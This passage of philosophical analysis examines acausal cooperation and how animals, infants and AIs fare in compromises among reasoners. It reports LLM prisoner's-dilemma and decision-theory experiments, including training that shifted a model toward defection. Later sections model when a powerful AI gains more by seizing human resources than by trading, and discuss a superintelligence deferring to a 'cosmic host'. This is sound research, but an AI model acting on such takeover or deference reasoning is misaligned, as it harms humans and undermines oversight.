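Oesterheld cites Drescher for the claim that the two criteria differ and for the warning against narrow rules. However, Drescher seems to include more beings than the participants-only rule does. Readers of his book report that he draws the line at beings that make choices. In a passage quoted in Tom Clark's review of *Good and Real*, Drescher defines choice as examining what would be the case if one took this or that action, and then selecting an action according to one's preferences. Alice does this whenever she decides anything, though she has a different view of what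 would be the case if she cooperated.

This criterion would include Alice and nearly every adult human, whatever they thought about Newcomb's problem. But it is harder to defend to someone who wants only their own advantage. The symmetry Drescher relies on in *Transcript* holds between me and my potential benefactors, who can treat me well while ignoring Alice. To include her, Drescher would have to show that they could not reliably distinguish her from me, or give them a reason to care about her that does not depend on what they gain.

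## Animals and infants in a compromise made by reasoners

Unlike Alice, who can consider the argument for acausal cooperation and reject it, a hen or a newborn baby cannot consider it at all. Under the participants-only rule, neither has a term in the compromise utility function, so each counts only if participants care about it. How a non-reasoner fares depends on how much participants care about it and how much weight those participants' values carry.

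### An advocate with something to trade

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) describes how an advocate can win protection for beings that take no part in the bargain. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian because farm animals suffer. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty abroad. He eats meat because it is slightly more convenient and because, as a contractualist, he thinks animals do not matter morally. Victoria offers to give 1 percent of her own income to fight poverty if Paul becomes a vegetarian. He accepts because this small sacrifice will send several hundred dollars a year to the poor. Victoria roughly doubles the animal suffering she prevents.

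Ord calls this moral trade, because a difference in moral views makes it possible. As with the rule against confining pigs that Beth obtained from Ann, the animals contribute nothing and Paul need not change his mind about them, though he might. Ord mentions Aristotle's view that people become just by acting justly, and suggests that someone who gives up meat as part of a deal may become more compassionate.

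In an acausal compromise, Victoria can cooperate with Paul without living near him or knowing that he exists. Suppose Paul lives on a planet where nobody cares about animals. A bargain among its inhabitants would give the animals nothing. But if distant participants care about animals wherever they are, Paul has a reason to spare the ones near him, because sparing them is evidence that others will relieve poverty in places he cannot reach.

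This also helps with Carruthers's example of Astrid, whose cruelty to her cat in space could never upset anyone else. A compromise counts what participants want to happen, whether or not they find out what happened. If Astrid is a participant and enough others want nobody to torture cats anywhere, she has a reason to leave the cat alone. Likewise, telling participants not to think about factory farms would not remove their objection to them.

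Ordinary moral trade requires a lot of trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul has stopped eating meat and that he would not have stopped anyway. Ord also worries that someone indifferent to animals might start eating meat, hoping to be paid to stop. Paul could not exploit distant participants this way, because they cannot watch his diet or pay him. But the animals' protection then depends on his choice being correlated with the choices of those participants.

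Ord warns that a trade guarantees an improvement only by the standards of the people who make it. Victoria, a vegetarian who also cares about poverty, might agree to eat meat again if Paul offered to give enough money to the poor, and the animals would have no way to refuse the trade. Some vegetarians would reject it because they think eating meat is wrong for them whatever else it achieves.

### How much a share of the weight buys

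Suppose all the value systems in the compromise value human welfare, but only those with 30 percent of the weight count a unit of animal suffering as fully as a unit of human welfare. The rest ignore animal suffering. A reform would prevent *k* units of animal suffering but reduce human welfare by 1 unit. In the compromise, the benefit counts as 0.3*k* and the loss as 1, so participants should carry out the reform only if *k* is more than about 3.33. On an impartial view, *k* need only be more than 1.

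If a further 10 percent of the weight belongs to value systems that favour the suffering, the benefit falls to 0.3*k* − 0.1*k*, or 0.2*k*, so *k* must be more than 5.

| Whose values decide | Value of averting one unit of animal suffering | Reform goes ahead if *k* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone who counts animals fully** | 1 | 1 |
| **Compromise, 30 percent in favour of animals** | 0.3 | 3.33 |
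| **The same, with 10 percent in favour of suffering** | 0.2 | 5 |
| **Someone indifferent to animals** | 0 | never |

A reform that averts 4 units would pass under the first compromise and fail under the second. If those who favour suffering had 30 percent of the weight, the two sides would cancel out and the suffering would count for nothing in the compromise. Above 30 percent, the compromise would give participants a reason to cause it.

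These percentages measure weight, not numbers of people, so they may depend partly on how rich and powerful the animals' advocates are. Mild concern for animals among the other parties also lowers the required *k*. In the first compromise, *k* would need to be only about 2.7 if the other 70 percent counted animal suffering at a tenth of human welfare instead of ignoring it.

An animal has no term of its own in the sum, but if it has many advocates it can do better than a weak participant. If a beggar's values carry 1 percent of the weight and nobody else cares about them, a unit of benefit to those values counts for 0.01, while averting a unit of a pig's suffering counts for 0.3.

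### What joining changes

On joining the first compromise, someone indifferent to animals raises the weight they give animal suffering from 0 to 0.3, while someone devoted to animals lowers it from 1 to 0.3. The devoted person will now pass up a chance to avert 2 units of animal suffering when doing so means losing 1 unit of other value, though she would have taken it on her own. She accepts this because she expects people elsewhere who are indifferent to animals to start helping them.

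Whether the animals gain depends on which opportunities exist to help them. Suppose the universe consists of ten equal regions, three controlled by people devoted to animals and seven by people indifferent to them. Each region has one opportunity to prevent 4 units of suffering and, depending on the case, either one or six opportunities to prevent 2 units each. Using any opportunity reduces human welfare by 1 unit. Without a compromise, the people devoted to animals use every opportunity in their own regions, and the indifferent people use none. Under the compromise, all ten regions use only the opportunity to prevent 4 units.

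| Chances to avert 2 in each region | Suffering averted without / with the compromise | Human welfare given up without / with the compromise |
|---|---|---|
| **One** | 18 / 40 | 6 / 10 |
| **Six** | 48 / 40 | 21 / 10 |

If each region has one smaller chance, the animals do much better under the compromise. The indifferent lose 4 units of human welfare, so they need something in return, as Paul did. If each region has six smaller chances, the animals suffer more than they would have without the compromise, but everyone who takes part is better off by their own values. The devoted see 8 fewer units of suffering averted, but they value human welfare too, and it rises by 11 units. The indifferent also gain 11 units.

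Oesterheld thinks that someone who cares more about suffering than most participants do, but lives in a civilization with average concern for it, should not try to shift that civilization's concern from nature or happiness to suffering. If she did, people who care less than average would probably push the other way in other civilizations. The advice changes if her civilization is far from the participants' average. For example, if participants give animal suffering an average weight of 0.3, even one who cares nothing for animals has a reason to promote concern for them in a society where the weight is only 0.1, and even a devoted one has a reason to promote other values in a society where it is 0.6.

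In *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, another post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Lukas Gloor suggests that participants should do whatever work they are best placed to do for any of the participating value systems. Someone who could do an extraordinary amount for one value system should perhaps work for that one alone. A meat company executive who doesn't care about animals might be in this position.

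### What participants probably care about

The figure of 30 percent is only an assumption, and the evidence about participants' real values is weak. Oesterheld observes that most people care about animals to some extent, though usually more about cats and dogs than about pigs and cows. His impression is that most people in Western countries would like bullfighting abolished but don't care enough about animals to give up meat. Such concern protects animals when people have little to lose by it.

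People who accept acausal cooperation may care more about animals than the average person does. Oesterheld looks at surveys of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their resources, and of readers of LessWrong and a related blog. Among LessWrong readers, about ten times as many would leave the thousand dollars in Newcomb's problem as would take it. Respondents also showed significantly more concern for animals than is usual in Western industrialized countries.

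But these communities are small, and their members may share both views by historical accident. Oesterheld compares them to computer users in 1970, who were very unlike today's users. If acausal cooperation became popular, the typical participant might care about animals no more than anyone else does. Gloor's second post for CLR (the Center on Long-Term Risk) suggests correcting for such accidents, perhaps by also surveying the moral intuitions of people who are sceptical of the theory.

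Studies of philosophers offer little evidence about how much weight the compromise would give animals. Philosophers' answers to Newcomb's problem hardly correlate with their answers to the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Ethicists are much more likely than other people to condemn eating meat, but they differ little, if at all, in what they eat. Oesterheld thinks the compromise should count only preferences that guide people's actions, so disapproval of factory farming that never affects what anyone does would give animals no weight.

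Distant participants may also think differently about animals on Earth than they would about animals nearby, as people often do with distant things. Oesterheld cites a 2013 study by Bain and colleagues, in which people imagined society in 2050 after changes such as the legalization of marijuana. Their support for a policy tended to depend more on whether they thought it would make people more caring and moral than on its effects on crime, poverty or technology. If distant participants are similar, they may want us to treat animals well mainly because they want us to be kind, which resembles the indirect protection that Carruthers offered.

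Oesterheld treats this finding as tentative because the researchers did not ask directly about the welfare of those living in each future, and participants may have seen kindness as a sign of welfare. He adds that a devout Jain and a devout Salafist Muslim probably mean different things by benevolence, since a Jain's idea of it would include insects and many other people's would not.

Most participants are probably evolved beings or their descendants, so evolution also provides evidence about whom they care about. Oesterheld is reasonably confident that many extraterrestrials care about satisfying the preferences of some other agents. But his example is "innocent" agents who can reciprocate, and several of the works he cites are about how reciprocity supports cooperation. This is a good reason to expect concern for possible partners, whom mutual-advantage theories already cover, but not much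 reason to expect concern for animals such as hens.

How much the smallest animals count depends especially on what participants believe. A preference utilitarian, who wants to satisfy the preferences of every being that has any, might find that insects outweigh everyone else because there are so many of them. In the compromise, insects count only as far as participants care about them, and Oesterheld is unsure how much suffering in such small minds matters. In a comment on *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, a later post about acausal cooperation on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader points out that similar reasoners will make correlated judgements about which beings are conscious and how much they matter. If we wrongly think that insects feel nothing, the participants most like us probably think so too, and adding more of them will not correct the mistake.

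The later titles in CLR's *Overview* of research on acausal cooperation, listed for 2017 and 2023, are about bargaining, distant civilizations and AI, not animals. The Center says the subject is not a current priority.

### Looking at species from the outside

Oesterheld also argues, without relying on surveys, that acausal cooperation favours universalist values, which many participants share, over values that matter only to a particular group. Suppose ten participants each give half their concern to welfare in general and half to their own country. A unit of resources spent on welfare is worth 0.5 to each of them, or 5 in all. A unit spent on one participant's country is worth 0.5 to that participant and nothing to the others. All ten therefore do better if they all spend their resources on welfare.

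Oesterheld applies this to the moral circle, the range of beings whose welfare a person cares about. A member of another species on a distant planet might care about Earth's inhabitants because they can suffer, but not because they are American or human. He concludes that participants should encourage people to care less about nation, race and species as such.

This is a good argument against favouring humans just because they are human, but it does not show that distant participants care about pigs. They could be impartial between species and still care only about beings with language or high intelligence. Oesterheld imagines a distant civilization of billions of happy, law-abiding and artistic beings who look ugly to us, and who enslave or kill trillions of less intelligent creatures every year. Someone who cares only about intelligent beings would judge this civilization very good. He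 suspects that many people who care about distant ugly aliens at all would also care about the less intelligent creatures, and would judge the civilization much more harshly. He adds that many participants may judge our own civilization badly if we continue to mistreat animals. These claims are plausible, but they rest on intuition.

Oesterheld recognizes that the argument from shared concerns also has exceptions. Some agents care only about their own group, so they lose when resources move to shared concerns. Others may care about general welfare only after they have secured enough for themselves.

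Participants might also care more about animals if they knew more. Suppose a thirsty woman asks for a glass of water without knowing it is poisoned. Most people think we should act on what she would want if she knew. Similarly, many people approve of eating meat but know little about slaughterhouses or how similar animal minds are to ours. If the compromise counted their informed preferences, and this raised the weight behind animals from 30 to 50 percent, a reform would need to avert only 2 units of suffering instead of 3.33.

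Oesterheld recommends idealizing other people's values only in ways they would accept themselves, though he admits that in practice it is very hard to know what those ways are. This restriction guards against the assumption that everyone would agree with us if they were better informed. Oesterheld thinks that many lovers of nature would change their minds if they understood how much wild animals suffer, but he realizes they might think he would change his if he spent more time contemplating the beauty of nature.

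### Whether infants fare better than animals

Carruthers's case for infants' rights relied on adults' love for them, but distant participants have no attachment to human babies. To them, a human baby and a piglet are both young animals of foreign species, and if they care about suffering wherever it occurs, they may care about both equally. Human participants' love for their own children still counts, but in a large universe it may carry very little weight. Oesterheld mentions a mother who thinks that everyone would prefer her son to other children if they spent enough time with him. Few other participants would accept spending time with her son as a way of idealizing their values.

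An updateless participant might want protection for civilizations that have not yet thought of acausal cooperation, and she may have a similar reason to protect babies. She was once a baby herself, and a policy of sparing only those who already reason would have left her unprotected for years. Nobody can tell at birth which babies will become participants and which will grow up to be like Alice, so a policy of protecting babies for this reason would have to cover nearly all of them. It would not cover hens, or people whose cognitive disabilities will always prevent them from reasoning about such choices. Their protection would still depend on whether participants care about them.

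### Cooperation without kindness

Oesterheld imagines a species called the Namuhs, who live in a part of the universe that we can never reach. They have art, science and humour, and think about problems like Newcomb's more readily than humans do. But they care only about Namuhs, and are unmoved by the suffering of other species. Oesterheld uses them as an example of a value system that we can do nothing to benefit, and acknowledges that their view is much narrower than most human speciesism. A Namuh baby would be safe among them because it is a Namuh, but any farm animals they kept would have no advocates, however well the Namuhs reasoned about cooperation.

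The Namuhs have little to gain from a compromise with us, since nothing that happens here matters to them. Oesterheld requires participants to care about what happens where other participants live. This excludes some of the narrowest value systems, but it does not favor kind ones. His other examples include a civilization of mathematicians who want interesting theorems proved somewhere in the universe and a queen who wants as many paperclips as possible. They care about distant events but not about whether a hen is in pain.

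The sadists' donation game shows that better cooperation can also make things worse for non-reasoners. Suppose twenty sadists play for hours of torture, with the same payoffs as in Hofstadter's game. Each gets 5 hours if they all defect (100 in total) and 38 if they all cooperate (760 in total). Oesterheld says the moral choice would be to defect. The sadists' reason to cooperate would be just as strong if the victims were animals.

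Such participants may be rare. Oesterheld says that most human sadists probably have other goals too, that many recognize their urges as wrong, and that almost everyone regards suffering and premature death as bad. If so, 10 percent probably far overstates the weight behind suffering. But the weight would be low because few participants happen to have such values, not because cooperation excludes them.

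### Using cooperation to help animals

The main reply is that concern for animals need not come from acausal cooperation. Someone who already cares about animals can keep that value and cooperate because cooperating helps animals more than acting alone would. This is roughly Oesterheld's position.

To separate caring about others from helping them for one's own ends, Oesterheld quotes a comparison by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. One philosopher recommends selfishness for an altruistic reason, arguing that society does better when people don't meddle in one another's affairs. Another recommends altruism for a selfish reason, arguing that kind people are happier and more successful. Cooperation, whether causal or acausal, provides only selfish reasons to help others. Oesterheld adds that people's concern for others is genuine even though it evolved because it helped spread their genes.

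The reply largely succeeds in defending the practice. An animal advocate can join the compromise without becoming callous, and joining may let her prevent much more suffering. But where she lives, she must give animal suffering the compromise's weight of 0.3 rather than her own weight of 1, and leave some animals to suffer whom she would otherwise have helped. She can accept this whenever the gains elsewhere are larger if she thinks only about the total amount of suffering, but if she thinks she owes something to the particular animals in her care, she may feel that she has traded away help she owed them.

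The reply does not support the claim that cooperation is the basis of ethics, which Drescher hoped to defend and Oesterheld rejects. If it were the basis, the gains from cooperation would explain why torturing a cat is wrong. But participants gain from sparing the cat only because some of them already care about it. Cooperation can spread the concern of 30 percent of participants to regions where the other 70 percent live, but it depends on that concern already existing. Carruthers raised a similar objection to appointing representatives for animals in a contract.

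A defender could answer that an animal's welfare matters only in the sense that someone cares about it. Oesterheld might be sympathetic to this, since he does not believe in objective moral truths. But even on that view, Victoria's concern for pigs does not depend on what other participants want. If they all stopped caring about pigs, the compromise would give her no reason to protect them, but she would still want to.

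## AI systems as partners, as patients and as the stronger party

In people, the abilities to suffer, to reason about cooperation and to help or harm others usually develop together. An AI system may have any of them without the others. For example, a system that feels nothing could reason about correlated choices as well as any person, and a system that can suffer could be unable to reason about them. AI could also become so powerful that humans would be in the position of the creatures Hume imagined, who were too weak to resist the people they lived among.

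### Why AI systems may make good partners

Oesterheld suggests that two AIs built on the same decision theory may be more strongly correlated than two humans are. Two AIs may run the same program, whereas two people who accept the same argument still differ in upbringing, mood and much else that affects what they do. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, add that many AI agents already use the same language model. Even models from different companies often make similar mistakes and strategic choices.

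Correlation alone doesn't produce cooperation. Two copies of Alice, the causal decision theorist, would be perfectly correlated, and both would defect. Kundu and colleagues therefore tested what nine models do when told that they resemble the other player. Each model played single-round prisoner's dilemma games after reading how similar it was to its opponent, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time.

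Six models always defected at a score of 0 percent, and each began to cooperate in every game at some score between 60 and 80 percent. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100 percent. Its usual reason was that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 percent of its games at a score of 80 percent, but its cooperation fell to zero at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random at every score.

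Correlated reasoning roughly recommends a switch somewhere in this range. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Let *s* be the chance that the other player's reasoning leads to the same choice as mine. If the other player would otherwise defect, as the models usually assumed, cooperating is worth 2*s* and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when *s* is above 50 percent. If the other player would otherwise do the opposite of what I do, cooperating is better only when *s* is above 75 percent.

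The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mainly for their own gain, more like Oesterheld's participants than the saint who helps everyone. Up to 96 percent of their explanations at high scores included arguments about superrationality, and concern for the players' joint welfare was mostly absent.

But a model can treat itself as similar to another even when their choices aren't correlated. Kundu and colleagues told some models that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which can't predict how anyone will play. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated at high scores. Two other models mostly ignored the meaningless scores, but at 100 percent one cooperated about a quarter of the time and the other about two thirds of the time. Anyone who can invent a similarity score could exploit such models.

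Similar reasoners may also struggle when they need to do different things. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that copies of a model could benefit from knowing they were copies in games that reward matching choices. In games where the two copies had to take different roles, they tended to make the same choice and do badly. Distant participants in a compromise may find this easier, since their circumstances differ and each can do what it is best placed to do.

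### Which decision theory language models favour

In 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues published DTBench, a set of questions about situations like Newcomb's problem. According to Epoch AI, a research group, 407 of the 537 questions have correct answers and test whether a model understands decision theories, and the other 130 ask about the model's own attitudes. According to a summary in *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models were more likely to leave the thousand dollars.

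Models now answer questions about the theories very accurately. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, report that Claude Fable 5 answered 98 percent of the 407 questions correctly, where random guessing would score 40 percent. The attitude results also follow the earlier pattern. The AI company Anthropic, quoted by Kundu and colleagues, says that in its tests of Claude Opus 4.7, greater capability went with more favourable attitudes to evidential decision theory.

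These attitude scores are imprecise. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* describes a question about whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer when it notices that the program will make an agent behave more as causal decision theory recommends. The benchmark counts "no" as the causal answer, but someone could say no without accepting causal decision theory.

The models don't seem to be simple evidential decision theorists either. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* also reports an informal test from early 2026, in which the models left the thousand dollars in Newcomb's problem but chose to smoke in a puzzle called the Smoking Lesion. In that puzzle, smoking is harmless, but the same condition causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. Causal decision theorists smoke, while a simple evidential reasoner would abstain because smoking is evidence of having the condition. A third theory, functional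 decision theory, gives both of the models' answers. It recommends choosing as if one were settling what every agent with the same decision procedure will do. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that when researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which theory was correct, each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. This theory also recommends cooperating with a copy of oneself, so a model that follows it could take part in acausal cooperation.

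The same post describes how training can change a model's view. The researchers had Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, play prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. If both copies cooperate, each gains a point, and if both defect, neither gains anything. If only one defects, it gains two points and the other loses one. In each round of training, they collected 16 answers to the same problem, scored each against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above average.

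If 8 of the 16 cooperate, a cooperator meets 7 cooperators and 8 defectors and averages about −0.07 points, while a defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 defectors and averages about 1.07. Training therefore reinforces defection. As defection spreads, the group's average falls from 0.5 to zero, but a cooperator never scores better than a defector in the same group.

After 70 such steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On the attitude questions, 24 answers moved from purely evidential to purely causal, and 2 moved the other way. The researchers chose this simple set-up to make the effect easy to observe, and they don't know how large it would be in ordinary training. Still, the result suggests developers could unintentionally make an AI more or less like Alice.

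### Cooperating with distant AIs

Some of the agents elsewhere in a large universe are probably AIs, and not all of them will want what their makers intended. Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* calls an AI misaligned if its values differ greatly from those its makers intended. Whether acausal cooperation gives us a reason to help such AIs depends on whether our choices are analogous to theirs and whether we can promote their values.

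The argument for acausal cooperation is almost the same whatever one values, so a person who accepts it might have equally good evidence that others will accept it, whether or not they share that person's goals. Finnveden counters that our decisions may be the strongest evidence about agents who are especially like us, and that this likeness may include shared values. Weighing both arguments, he estimates that his choices are at least 10 percent as much evidence about humans with different values as about humans who share his.

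He thinks a correlation with AIs is less likely. The decisions may also be very different, since people today are deciding how to build AI, with little idea of what distant agents want. A misaligned AI that has taken control of its region will be deciding how to use that region, and will probably know much more about which other values exist.

The weaker the correlation between two groups, the larger the gains a deal between them must produce. Suppose humans and distant AIs are each 10 percent as correlated with the other side as with their own. For a deal to benefit both, each side must then typically provide more than 10 units for the other's values for each unit it gives up for its own. If the figure is 1 percent, each must provide more than 100 units.

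Finnveden finds it even harder to say what we could do for distant AIs. We might worry slightly less about an AI taking over here, since some distant AIs may share its values, but he doesn't think this significantly reduces the value of making AI do what its makers intend. We might also try to give an AI that ends up with the wrong goals at least some desirable inclinations, such as a willingness to trade and avoid conflict with other civilizations. He calls this topic "very gnarly" and finds it hard to tell which changes would do more good than harm. Distant AIs could therefore be participants even though we have no reliable way to help them.

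### Unfeeling reasoners and suffering patients

Consciousness is not among the conditions for taking part. Suppose an AI feels nothing but reasons about cooperation as we do, and its goal is for interesting theorems to be proved by anyone, anywhere. The compromise utility function includes a term for this goal but none for a pig in pain. If no participant cares about pigs, participants should therefore use a spare resource to prove a theorem rather than to relieve the pig. The ranking is the same under mutual-advantage theory if the AI has something to trade.

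An advocate of acausal cooperation can reply that participants would promote the AI's goal only as a way of promoting their own, just as a company may pay a supplier it doesn't care about. This makes the result less strange, but the resource still goes to the theorem.

Many present-day AI agents would not qualify as partners even if they reasoned well. Kundu and colleagues describe agents that pursue goals their users give them. An agent that only books flights, for example, has no goal of its own that concerns anything beyond the visible universe. If it joined a compromise on its user's behalf, the sum would include the user's values rather than the agent's.

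An AI that can suffer but doesn't reason about correlated choices, like a hen, counts only if participants care about it. The same may be true of an AI that understands the argument but cannot act, perhaps because its makers run it in a sealed environment and ignore its output. Oesterheld lists the ability to help others among the conditions for cooperation, and even weak participants can help someone. If an AI never makes a choice that affects anyone, other agents have no such choice to be correlated with. If the restriction is temporary, updateless participants who might have been in the same position have a reason to protect the AI.

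Such AIs may have fewer advocates than animals do. A person can see that a dog is in pain, but an AI's behaviour might show nothing of what it feels. An AI that chats warmly will attract sympathy whether or not it feels anything, while one that schedules deliveries probably won't. A mutual-advantage theorist can add little to the case for protecting them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that AIs should have certain legal rights because this would make humans safer. A right not to suffer needless harm, which the law already gives some animals, would do little to make humans safer, so their argument doesn't support it.

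However, a little concern could protect a great many AIs, because one design may run in a vast number of copies. Suppose a change to the design would reduce human welfare by 1 unit and spare each of a million copies a thousandth of a unit of suffering, or 1,000 units in total. If value systems with only 5 percent of the weight included concern for AI suffering, the benefit would still count as 50 units in the compromise. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, guesses that the number and sophistication of digital minds may be doubling about every year. Because AIs are so easy to copy, a careless developer could also cause suffering on this scale.

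Developers can also move an AI between these positions. If they taught an AI that suffers to reason about correlated choices and let it act on its conclusions, it could gain a term in the sum. Training like Kimi's might later remove that term. The AI's claim to help in its own right would then depend on how developers had trained it, even if it suffered just as much throughout.

### Legal rights for AIs

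If AI were the stronger party, it would be a problem for humans instead of the other way round. Salib and Goldstein start from an earlier stage, when each side can still seriously harm the other. They expect humans and AIs with conflicting goals to face a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting means trying to permanently disable or destroy the other side.

Suppose humans and AIs each get a payoff of 3 if they leave each other alone and 1 if they fight. If only one side attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue that existing law makes conflict more likely, and propose giving AIs the basic private-law rights that corporations already have. AIs could then make contracts, own property and go to court. An AI that can keep what it earns has a reason to work for people instead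 of fighting them, and in the long run trade creates a great deal of value that violence would destroy.

If trade adds 2 to what each side gets from peace, peace is worth 5 and attacking a peaceful opponent is still worth 4. A side that expects peace should therefore keep it, but a side that expects an attack should still attack, because fighting is worth 1 and surrendering is worth 0. Rights thus make peace possible but don't guarantee it. Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights are "not a panacea" and that a catastrophic conflict could still arise. They suggest that the law might also impose duties on AIs, but think the rights have to come first.

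This is a mutual-advantage argument for including a party that many people would prefer to exclude. It doesn't require AIs to be conscious or humans to care about them. Like other mutual-advantage arguments, it applies only when each side has something to gain from the other.

### When humans have little to offer

A defender of the proposal could appeal to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can design 100 chips or cook 50 meals, while a person can design 1 chip or cook 5 meals. The AI gives up 2 chips for each meal it cooks. If it buys meals from the person for 1 chip each, it saves 1 chip per meal, and the person earns 5 chips an hour instead of the 1 they could design themselves.

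This shows that the AI does better by trading with the person than by having nothing to do with her. It may do better still by taking her land and electricity and using them to run another machine that cooks 50 meals an hour. Like the master who could hold down a servant, the AI has to compare its gain from an agreement with what it could seize, minus the losses from seizing it. The following figures are illustrative.

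| | AI's gain from trade | Value to the AI of what humans hold | AI's losses from seizing it | AI does better by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Early AI** | 5 | 6 | 4 | trading (5 against 2) |
| **Much stronger AI** | 1 | 10 | 0 | seizing (10 against 1) |

As AI improves, all three quantities are likely to shift against humans. The AI needs human work less because machines can do it, the AI can do more with the same land and energy, and humans are less able to resist. Salib and Goldstein's argument therefore holds while the two sides need each other, but it does not protect humans who have nothing the AI wants except their resources.

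Humans might live on rent and dividends instead of wages, but only if the AI respects their property. Hume's creatures could also have been rich, but only if humans had respected theirs.

A stronger reply is that AIs may need property law among themselves. If the strongest AI could take what humans own, weaker AIs might fear being next and defend property law for everyone. This would work if nobody could distinguish humans from weaker AIs, but AIs probably could do so easily. Carruthers similarly thought people could safely exclude animals because everyone can see who is human.

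Unlike Hume's creatures, humans build the stronger party, so they can try to give it concern for humans, or a disposition to keep agreements, before it becomes powerful. If this works, however, the AI's design protects them whether or not they have anything to trade.

### What an acausal reason would add

An AI that could safely seize everything might still hold back because, like a player on the donation ladder, it doesn't know whether anyone stands above it. An AI that humans had just built would have good reason to think older and stronger agents exist.

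This protection could disappear as the AI learned more. *Implications of ECL* points out that people who use evidential decision theory can influence only what they haven't yet learned about, so learning more can reduce their influence. An AI that explored its surroundings and found nobody stronger would lose its reason to spare us, unless it was already following an updateless policy. Finnveden worries that people might learn too much too early, or make unwise commitments in a race to commit first. He suggests it might be good to keep early AI systems from thinking about these subjects until both they and we are more competent.

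The AI might also apply the participants-only rule, which could exclude most humans, since most have never heard of acausal cooperation and some of those who have heard of it reject it. An updateless agent whose own civilization was once like ours still has a reason to protect us, but this reason is weaker for an AI whose makers designed it to be updateless from the start.

Finnveden considers another reason for restraint, which doesn't depend on human reasoning or on fear of anyone stronger. An AI that takes acausal cooperation seriously might give humanity "a solar-system-sized utopia" instead of killing us, because distant agents want this. Those agents would have to value preserving distant civilizations like ours more than anything else the AI could do for them with the same resources.

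Agents who want an AI to preserve us might not have to value our preservation very much. Our galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so an AI that controlled it would give up a tiny fraction of its resources by leaving us one. Suppose using that star is worth 1 to the AI's own goals, and leaving it to us is worth 2,000 to the goals of those agents. Even if their values had only 0.1 percent of the weight in a compromise with the AI, leaving us the star would count as 2, against 1 for using it.

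But humans would then depend on other agents' concern, as animals do. The ladder gives a strong AI a reason to leave us the kind of freedom it would want from someone stronger, but distant agents who merely find young civilizations interesting might be satisfied if the AI kept us in a well-run reserve. Neither consideration would influence an AI that accepts only causal reasons. Oesterheld says that perhaps the most important practical step his argument recommends is making sure that future superintelligent AIs reason correctly about decision theory, and humans who expect to become the weaker party have a selfish reason to agree.

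### What a new superintelligence would owe

Bostrom's draft discusses how a newly built superintelligence should behave towards others in the universe. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more very powerful agents whose preferences and agreements dominate on the largest scale. It might consist of advanced civilizations, superintelligent AIs, a god, or whoever runs the simulation if we live in one. The host may care about regions it cannot reach, and it can influence them if their inhabitants predict how it will respond to what they do.

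Bostrom wants a new superintelligence to be a "good cosmic citizen" that cooperates with the host, asks for little and follows whatever norms the host supports. It would even shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist. His reasons for this deference are partly prudential, since the host may reward or punish it. They are also moral. For example, a guest should follow the rules of the house, even if they seem odd.

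Bostrom says much less about what it would owe to weaker beings. In one of his examples, the other passengers in a sleeping compartment all want the window open, and you may have a moral reason to leave it open even though you are strong enough to close it. The host might also care about humans, animals and limited AIs, and a good citizen would then take them into account. But Bostrom thinks it may be wrong to insist that human interests come first. He lists several ways to share influence over cosmic norms, including one vote for each person, one for each civilization, one for each computing operation, and more votes for the powerful. He says we should not insist on whichever seems fairest to us. If the powerful got more votes, the weak would have little more say than the beggar had in his compromise with the millionaire.

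He also notes that some prudential reasons for following moral norms depend on uncertainty and might not hold in a better-informed civilization. He compares this to wanting people to choose while still behind a veil of ignorance. The strongest party on the ladder likewise loses its reason to cooperate once it is no longer uncertain.

*What can we say about the cosmic host?*, a critical post from 2026, argues that a rule which holds only because a stronger party can easily impose it is domination, not a norm. Under the post's definition, a norm needs several parties who expect one another to comply and can enforce the rule or show restraint in return. Hume made a similar distinction when he denied that the creatures he imagined could be parties to justice. The post adds that norms based on correlation require the parties to reason similarly, which very different civilizations may not do.

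The post nevertheless suggests that separate norms could exist for weaker civilizations whose behaviour the host cares about. Such norms might forbid us to contaminate a moon with simple life, or to make AIs suffer. Microbes and suffering AIs would then have some protection without being parties to any agreement, but only if powerful agents wanted them to have it.

Humans might fare better than most weak beings, because they would be satisfied with relatively little. Bostrom observes that we would much prefer one galaxy for certain to a 1 percent chance of a hundred. He also thinks cosmic norms may let each citizen use part of its resources for its own purposes. A superintelligence that cared about its makers could use that part to benefit them and still leave most of what it controlled to others.
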